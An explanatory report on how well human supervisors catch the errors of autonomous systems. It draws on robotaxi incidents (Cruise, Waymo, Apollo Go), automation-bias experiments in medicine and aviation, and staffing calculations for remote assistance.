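At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the intersection. She crossed the taxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two outside reports that Cruise had commissioned.

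| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The taxi's software predicts that the woman will cross its lane, and the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
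| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel causes the software to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but the software gave the command half a second later. The dragging was a separate mistake. The software had recorded a side impact and began a routine for leaving the traffic lane after a collision. Such a routine aims for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip.

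The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the taxi apparently behaved as its engineers had designed it to. They acknowledged in their technical report that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating it.

Cruise's remote staff connected quickly, saw the woman on the hood and heard the bumps. By then the taxi was already pulling over. If the taxi had needed a person's approval to move after a collision, the staff would probably have known enough to refuse. Koopman recommends a short wait of this kind. He suspects that Cruise's engineers chose a quick pullover because the city had complained about stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic. Waiting would have blocked a lane a little longer, which seems a minor drawback when the software hasn't identified what the car has hit.

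Help was also slow after the taxi stopped. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander made the call. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's response team rated it a minor collision. The team did not get a clear message about the dragging until 3:45 a.m., although the remote staff had watched it happen. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The regulator said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging the morning after the crash, which Cruise acknowledged in a statement.

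### What Waymo's remote staff can do

Waymo described its remote assistance in a February 2026 letter to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which was investigating the industry. About 70 people are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. When a car sends a question, the system assigns it to a free worker certified for that type of question. After answering, the worker is free to take another. Sometimes the worker only has to say whether the cabin is clean, and sometimes the worker has to provide a path around an obstacle.

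Waymo has a specialised team in the United States that deals with collisions, the police and towing. The team also has a tool that can prompt a car stopped in the outer lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training when Waymo wrote the letter. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for the centres abroad. The worker must then look at the scene and reply, so the average wait for advice is "a matter of seconds", though Waymo gives no exact figure. At 60 mph, a car covers 22 feet in 250 milliseconds and 440 feet in five seconds, so the time a person takes to understand the question matters much more than the network delay. Waymo does not rely on these workers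 to prevent collisions, and it reports that the car usually settles its question before anyone answers.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator's staff questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many failures remote staff prevent on an ordinary day. The failures that become public are mostly those in which help came too late or the car never requested it. The report also notes that one Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

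According to the letter, an alert should reach Waymo's staff about a tenth of a second after a collision, but the car will pull over with or without their confirmation. As in the Cruise crash, safety then depends on how reliably the software detects a person under the car.

### The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars at first handled the dark traffic lights well. But as the outage continued into the evening, their requests for confirmation built up and swamped the remote staff, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing the following March. Fortune (2025) described some cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

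According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo did not cancel trips at once, because its practice is to get riders to their destinations. It suspended the service after the utility's forecasts for restoring power proved too optimistic, then told the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

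Waymo's data list 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, each lasting two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo says that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once, though some reports treated the stoppages as more than 1,500 separate stalled cars. If most of the stoppages happened at signals, there was about one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 crossings that Waymo reported.

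The emergency services had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January, Waymo had told the state regulator only that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

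Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately, as Waymo's pooled staff do.

### Why staffing for an average day fails

A simple queue shows how a well-staffed service can break down within minutes. In this example, the 70 workers on duty and the 800 cars in the blackout area are real figures, and the other numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that on an ordinary day the whole fleet sends 100 questions a minute and each takes a worker half a minute. Then 50 workers are busy on average. If the questions arrive independently, the number of workers needed has a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50). With 70 on duty, only about one question in 200 has to wait.

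When the power goes out, each of the 800 cars in the area needs an answer from a worker after every five minutes of driving, on average. The rest of the fleet still keeps 50 workers busy, which leaves 20 for the blackout. They can answer 40 questions a minute, but 160 arrive in the first minute.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting asks nothing new. Let *N* be the number of cars, *D* the minutes each drives between questions, *W* the wait for a free worker, *S* the minutes an answer takes, and *m* the number of answers the workers can give per minute. Each car asks one question every *D* + *W* + *S* minutes. Once the queue has settled, the cars together ask exactly as many questions as the workers can answer:

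*N* / (*D* + *W* + *S*) = *m*, so *W* = *N*/*m* − *D* − *S*

With 800 cars and 40 answers a minute, each car waits 20 − 5 − 0.5 = 14.5 minutes, so 580 cars are standing still in the queue at any moment.

| Workers on duty | Free for the blackout | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 14.5 minutes | 580 |
| 90 | 40 | 4.5 minutes | 360 |
| 110 | 60 | 1.2 minutes | 140 |

Almost eliminating the queue would take about 125 workers, 75 of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The original 70 already included a generous margin for chance variation, but they were too few because the blackout caused hundreds of cars to request help at the same time.

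The real queue may have been shorter than this one. The 1,593 long stops over the 11 hours average about two per car, but Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic. The real pool of workers may also have been smaller than 70, since workers can only answer the kinds of questions they are certified for.

Reducing requests for help is as useful as hiring more workers. If the cars in the example could drive for 20 minutes between requests instead of five, the same 20 workers could just keep up. Waymo took this approach with its software update for power cuts. It also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say by how much. The backup staff that Cummings wants for catastrophes would help only if they could still communicate with the cars.

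### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*. The cars didn't pull over first. The Next Web (2026) reported that some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

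*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose robotaxi stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message that gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

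Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* describes a similar case involving a 26-year-old livestreamer called Luka, who may be the same man. He reached customer service after more than a dozen calls in 30 minutes and was asked to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a safe place. Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting the stationary taxis, but the police reported no injuries. That was partly luck, because the taxis had stopped in fast traffic after dark.

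The cause was still under investigation when these reports appeared. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, they had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had a fault in their driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". If so, the engineers had chosen a response that may be harmless on a quiet street and used it on an elevated highway too.

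If Zhu is right, more remote staff would have made little difference, because they depend on the same connection. Without it, the car has to get to the roadside by itself. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars can do this when they lose contact, and Motional, Nuro and Zoox told the senator that theirs would also reach a safe state by themselves. The senator points out in the report that this assumes a car can get off the road without guidance. A car that loses its connection while it is already confused or stuck in a jam may not be able to.

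Apollo Go suspended its service across the city, then gradually restored it. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

### Waymo on the freeways, April to November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, lists these 13 events. It attributes them to software that failed to recognise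 the construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the robotaxi, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

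Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software so that they recognise construction zones more reliably and slow down if they might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter.

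On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the recent construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The danger was mainly to workers behind the cones, who rely on drivers to stay out.

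Waymo's remote staff respond to requests for help, but when a car fails to recognise a closure, it has nothing to trigger a request. The recall report mentions no requests before the cars entered. Staffing was not the problem, since even a worker with no other calls could not have responded without a request. The extra remote assistance added in June may help cars get out of construction zones, but it did not prevent three more from driving in.

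Cars with the same software can also repeat each other's mistakes, whereas human drivers don't all misread road signs in the same way. Five entries happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May, because the cars shared software and encountered the same kind of closure.

### Which supervisor would have helped

A supervisor's effect depends on where they sit and whether the car has to ask for help first. The table gives the likely effect of three kinds of supervisor: a trained driver in the car, a remote person who watches one car all the time and can stop it, and staff who wait for requests, as Waymo's do.

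| Event | Driver in the car | Remote person watching that car | Remote staff on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: hitting the woman | Might have prevented it | Probably too slow | No help |
| Cruise: dragging her | Very likely to prevent it | Only if the car had to wait for approval | Only if the car had to wait for approval |
| Blackout: long stops | Would have prevented nearly all | Would have prevented most | Helped, until requests outran the staff |
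| Wuhan: cars stuck in traffic | Would have driven most of them out | No help if the connection failed | No help if the connection failed |
| Freeway construction zones | Would probably have prevented most | Might have prevented many | No help without a request |

Koopman thinks a driver in the Cruise taxi could have prevented the dragging, and arguably the first impact as well, by slowing down when the woman got stuck in the next lane. The first impact is less certain because she entered the taxi's lane less than a second before it hit her, so the driver would have had to react while the road ahead of the taxi was still clear. To prevent the dragging, the driver would only have had to keep the car stopped after the impact.

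In Wuhan, someone got into Luka's car and drove it away, so that car still worked and lacked only a driver. In the blackout, a driver could have treated each dark signal as a four-way stop without asking anybody, as human taxi drivers did all over the city. On the freeways, Slade saw the warning signs and was frightened by them, and a person at the wheel could have acted on them. Since the suspension, Waymo has kept trained staff behind the wheel for its freeway tests.

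These judgements assume a driver who is paying attention, which is hard to guarantee after months of uneventful rides. They also don't justify a driver in every car. Putting one in each of the 800 cars in the blackout area would have taken more than 11 times as many people as Waymo has on remote duty for its whole fleet. Those drivers would mostly have prevented traffic jams, though a jam that delays an ambulance can lead to a death. Waymo's crash record on city streets also comes from cars without drivers.

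Having one person supervise the whole fleet would cost much less than having one for each car. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so a person with the closure schedule could have removed those ramps from the cars' routes before any car arrived. After the first entry on 18 May, the same person could have kept the remaining cars off that freeway, if the report arrived quickly enough. On the evening of the blackout, an earlier order to park would have taken cars off the road before the queue built up. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments have asked for a similar measure, a link that would send their "avoid the area" notices straight to Waymo's software. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative could not commit to it.

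## Whether human supervisors catch errors in time

A driver in the seat would have prevented or shortened most of the robotaxi failures above, but only if they were paying attention. Attention alone is not enough, because a person has to complete five steps to rescue a robot before the damage is done.

| Step | What the supervisor has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | Look at the robot or its display | The supervisor is looking at a phone |
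| Notice | Pick out the sign of trouble | The sign is small, brief or off screen |
| Understand | Work out what the sign means | The supervisor takes the wrong duct for the right one |
| Decide | Choose to step in | The supervisor expects the robot to sort it out |
| Act | Make the right correction in time | The supervisor steers the robot into a worse place |

If preventing harm from a robot's error takes five independent steps, and a supervisor gets each step right 90% of the time, the supervisor will succeed only 59% of the time. If each step also takes one second, the supervisor needs five seconds in total and can't prevent harm that is four seconds away.

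### An operator who looked away and a worker who answered wrongly

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited a second before responding, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit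 and killed her.

Uber's operator spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road and looked up about a second before impact. A phone in the car had been streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove, which made the operator's attention more important. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

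The second case, also from NTSB documents, occurred in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car came upon a school bus that had stopped with its warning signals on, and the car's software prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The software had already flagged the bus and its signals, so the worker did not have to stay alert for hours or spot the problem unprompted. The failure came at the third step, understanding the scene.

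People can also fail at the fourth step. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly around a test track for half an hour. The car reminded them to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. It then approached a stationary obstacle without braking, and 21 of them (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. Many had expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks whether a supervisor is watching the road would have detected the Uber operator's inattention but not this kind of failure.

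### Why a better machine makes a worse supervisor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, which engineers still cite. She argued that designers automate a task partly because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. The main part left to people is dealing with failures, which is often the hardest.

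Automation makes operators worse at taking over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, so an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for a few years may be out of practice when the machine fails. An operator who takes over suddenly also knows less about the recent history of the process than one who has been controlling it by hand. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator takes over when the trouble is already severe. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

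Evidence from medicine and aviation suggests that relying on automation can weaken some skills. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who routinely used AI to find adenomas, a type of growth, during colonoscopy. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. This was a single before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If robot supervisors are similar, they may remember how to move the controls but lose the habit of working out what should happen next.

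Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. She relied on the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. In his test, a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, and people had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

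Whether supervisors catch failures depends on how rare the failures are as well as how long the watch lasts. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

Improving a robot can still reduce the number of unnoticed failures, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of them. If a supervisor missed failures at the same rate as people missed targets in Wolfe's experiment, a robot that failed in 10% of operations would have about 1.6 unnoticed failures per 100 operations, because people missed 16% of targets at that frequency. A robot that failed in 1% would have about 0.3, because people missed 30%. Bainbridge's argument is a stronger objection to assuming that a supervisor will remain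 as useful when the robot improves.

### How long it takes to take over

A supervisor who notices an alarm at once still needs time to regain control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume driving when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those who had been reading were generally slower and varied more. People react faster in an emergency, but they may still drive poorly after taking the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again, during which a car at 60 mph travels more than half a mile.

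An alarm has to come early enough for even the slower supervisors to understand the situation and respond. The Uber car gave 0.2 seconds of warning, which was too little for anyone to react.

### Approving a wrong incision

Surgeons may approve a wrong action even when they have all the time they need. Morais and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Endoscopy*, showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with suggestions from a mock AI system for where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions they judged (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

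The small gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong suggestions is more informative than the alarming rate for wrong ones alone. Simple trust could explain a surgeon accepting every suggestion, but these surgeons rejected some and were not very good at choosing which. Under psychologists' standard model of such judgements, a surgeon with these acceptance rates who saw a correct and a wrong suggestion side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

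Suppose a real system suggested 100 cuts, 10 of them wrong, and surgeons responded at the same rates. They would reject about 4 of the 10 wrong cuts and approve the other 6. They would also reject about 21 of the 90 correct ones. About 8% of the approved cuts would still be wrong, only slightly below the 10% before review. In the earlier formula for a supervisor's value, the share of errors noticed would be at most 39%, and the supervisor would often interfere when the robot was right.

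Surgeons may have a better chance of catching errors in a real operation than in a still image. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, describes how surgeons work out the anatomy by pulling on tissue to see how it moves, gradually uncovering structures, and drawing on scans and what they feel through the instruments. A still image provides almost none of this information. A surgeon who can't tell from one image whether a tube is the right duct might find out by lifting the gallbladder and looking again.

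Using a mock system could have biased the acceptance rate in either direction. No patient would suffer from a careless answer, so the surgeons may have looked less carefully than they would in an operating room. But they also hadn't seen the system be right hundreds of times in a row, which might make surgeons less careful in real use. With only 71 judgements of wrong suggestions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 72%, and the range is probably wider because each surgeon made several of the judgements. The test is decent evidence that a surgeon's approval is a weak safeguard when the surgeon sees little besides the suggestion, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many wrong cuts surgeons would approve in practice.

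Checking whether a surgical robot is lined up with the patient seems similarly difficult. Before a robot places a screw in the spine, its software must match flat X-ray images to a three-dimensional scan, and a poor match puts the screw in the wrong place. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho et al. (2026) describe their own experiments with displays meant to help people judge the match. People told large errors from small ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify the match reliably. Cho et al. also describe an automated check that failed in more than 6% of cases.

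### What wrong advice does to people who know the answer

A person who accepts a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it is not always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden from them, doctors still gave the same one in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance, and much of the agreement evidently came from cases that misled both doctors and the AI.

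Effects were larger in experiments that gave people deliberately wrong advice. In a mammography experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, readers given correct advice were right about 80% of the time. When the advice was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong risk estimates lowered the share of trainee radiologists' correct decisions about patients from 84.0% to 67.3%. Experience protected people better in this study, with most of the loss among those early in their training and little change among advanced trainees.

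The best way to isolate a machine's influence is to record people's judgements before they see its output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38. The AI therefore made about 7% of all assessments worse. Time pressure did not make the new errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

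The same procedure gave a much better result in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Over 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they were right 96% of the time if they switched to its diagnosis, but only 32% of the time if they didn't. Deferring to the AI worked well because it was usually correct.

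Both results are relevant to robots. A supervisor who goes along with a very reliable robot will be right most of the time, but will miss the errors the supervisor is there to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this problem into acting on a machine's wrong advice and overlooking trouble because the machine raised no alarm. The medical experiments mostly test the first. The second may be more common in supervising robots, since a robot that has misread the scene usually carries on without raising an alarm.

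### When experts and novices step in

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) is a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In it, 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same run. In each tunnel the robot ran into trouble, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Each person could step in once, by marking a place on the map for the robot to go. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

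Novices stepped in earliest, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. People with more experience waited until the robot was closer to being stuck, because they knew it sometimes freed itself. The more experienced people also gave better help. Experts directed the robot away from the trouble, while in one tunnel novices and people with moderate experience sent it into a narrow passage it could not handle. On average, the robot covered more ground after help from either of the more experienced groups than it did alone, but the study did not detect an improvement after help from novices.

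In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made one serious mistake there, late in the run, when it chose to go back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed. This kind of mistake is harder to spot than a robot stuck against a wall, because the robot keeps driving smoothly and only someone keeping track of where it has been can tell that the direction is pointless.

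Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Of the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8, and those in between 4.2. If a company let people decide for themselves when they were ready to supervise, some would start before they were ready.

Only five participants were experts. The statistical analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The limit of one intervention per run may also have encouraged experts to hold back. Waiting was the right choice partly because this robot had a safe state. In a task without a safe state, reacting quickly, as the novices did, might work better.

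Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. They then wouldn't have to judge when it was in trouble, but the robot won't ask if it has chosen the wrong tunnel with high confidence.

### How many robots one person can watch

The number of robots that a person can look after depends on neglect time (*NT*), here the time a robot can run alone, and on interaction time (*IT*), the time the person then needs to put it right. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used them in 2003 to estimate what they called "fan-out", the number of robots per person:

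*N* = 1 + *NT*/*IT*

One person can manage *NT*/*IT* + 1 robots, where *NT* is how many minutes each robot can run alone and *IT* is how many minutes of attention it then needs. While the first robot runs alone, the person has time to attend to *NT*/*IT* others. If each robot can run for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can manage 6. If a robot needs attention all the time, as a surgical arm does in the middle of a cut, *NT* is zero and the person can manage only that one.

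The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation and that the person is never idle or confused. In practice, two robots may need help at once, and the person has to remember what each one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, added the resulting waiting times to *IT* in a simulation of drones. If each robot in the example above waits two minutes for its turn, and the supervisor then takes an extra minute to work out what has happened to it, the limit falls from 6 robots to 1 + 10/5 = 3.

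In one simulation, delays in human responses cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%. The longest delays occurred when people had lost track of the situation and didn't realise a drone needed them. Even when the drones did nearly everything and the person stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. More automation can let a robot run alone for longer, but the person may then need more time to catch up.

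Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars to each remote worker is plausible by this formula. If an answer takes half a minute, each car would have to drive for at least 21 minutes between questions, and longer if workers are to have slack for overloads like the one the San Francisco blackout caused.

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can help if somebody knows which ones need it. Finding undetected errors takes far more attention. Suppose a supervisor checks six robots in turn for 10 seconds each, returning to each one every minute. If a robot makes a mistake that can be seen and corrected for only 15 seconds, the supervisor will look at that robot within those 15 seconds only about 42% of the time. Even a perfectly attentive supervisor would miss the other mistakes. A company can therefore assign one person dozens of robots that reliably signal when they need help and can wait for it, but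 perhaps only one or two that fail without signaling.

### What has helped in tests

Handing the task back to the person now and then is one of the better-supported ways to help supervisors catch errors. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engines and occasionally failed to correct a fault. People caught few of these failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then had to watch the engines themselves for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had not watched the engines themselves. The same approach would suit a factory or a bomb robot's practice range, but it would be harder to justify in a robotaxi with passengers if the person drives worse than the software.

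Practice with a failing machine also helps supervisors catch errors, up to a point. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail. More checking did not guarantee a right answer, and some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. Classroom knowledge seems to offer less protection than experience. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by its errors, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

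Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, want trainee surgeons to take regular "AI-off" tests. They note that aviation authorities already expect pilots to keep flying by hand. Nobody has yet shown that such tests improve supervision in surgery, but they would at least identify trainees who can no longer work without AI.

Another measure is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who used these methods followed wrong AI advice less often than those who simply got the advice with an explanation. They also liked these methods less, which matters if staff can bypass them.

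Recording an answer before seeing a machine's advice can make people more stubborn as well as more independent. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the work. It is therefore most useful where the machine's errors are serious and fairly common, and could do harm with a machine as accurate as the one for ear diseases. Even then, the records would show how often people change a right answer to a wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision for this purpose. A hospital that kept such records for a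 surgical robot would know within months whether its surgeons were checking the robot's proposals or just approving them.

A machine can withhold predictions when its confidence is low, so that people don't follow wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made fewer errors overall when the AI did this, but they missed more patients who had the condition, possibly because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A robot that stops reporting when its confidence is low could mislead its supervisor in the same way, so reporting the low confidence would be safer.

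Planted errors give supervisors something to find when real errors are rare. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In a laboratory test of a related idea, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) interrupted long searches with short bursts in which weapons were common and participants got immediate feedback. Participants missed fewer of the rare weapons that followed, but they also raised more false alarms, because they had become more willing to report a weapon rather than better at recognising one. Accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses is usually worthwhile if the robot can pause safely.

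A warehouse could test supervisors during normal work by showing them a recording of a failed grasp among the live camera feeds. A hospital can't deliberately show a surgeon a wrong cutting line during a real operation, because the surgeon might follow it. It would have to use simulators or recorded operations, where surgeons know they're being tested and probably pay closer attention than usual.

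## Surgery: what robots have done alone and what surgeons still do

In most robotic operations, a surgeon at a console steers every movement, so nobody has to catch the robot's bad decisions. Surgeons used the da Vinci, the best-known system of this kind, in about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Research robots have done more by themselves, though mostly on animals and for one part of an operation at a time.

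### Levels of surgical autonomy

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the six-level scale for surgical robots is adapted from the one for cars. The table applies the scale to gallbladder removal, using the definitions in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | Name | What it would mean in a gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|
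| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon works with hand-held instruments |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon steers the robot's instruments throughout |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon points out the duct, and the robot places a clip under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot clips and cuts by itself while a surgeon watches, ready to take over |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot does the whole operation, and a surgeon rarely steps in |
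| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot operates with no surgeon involved |

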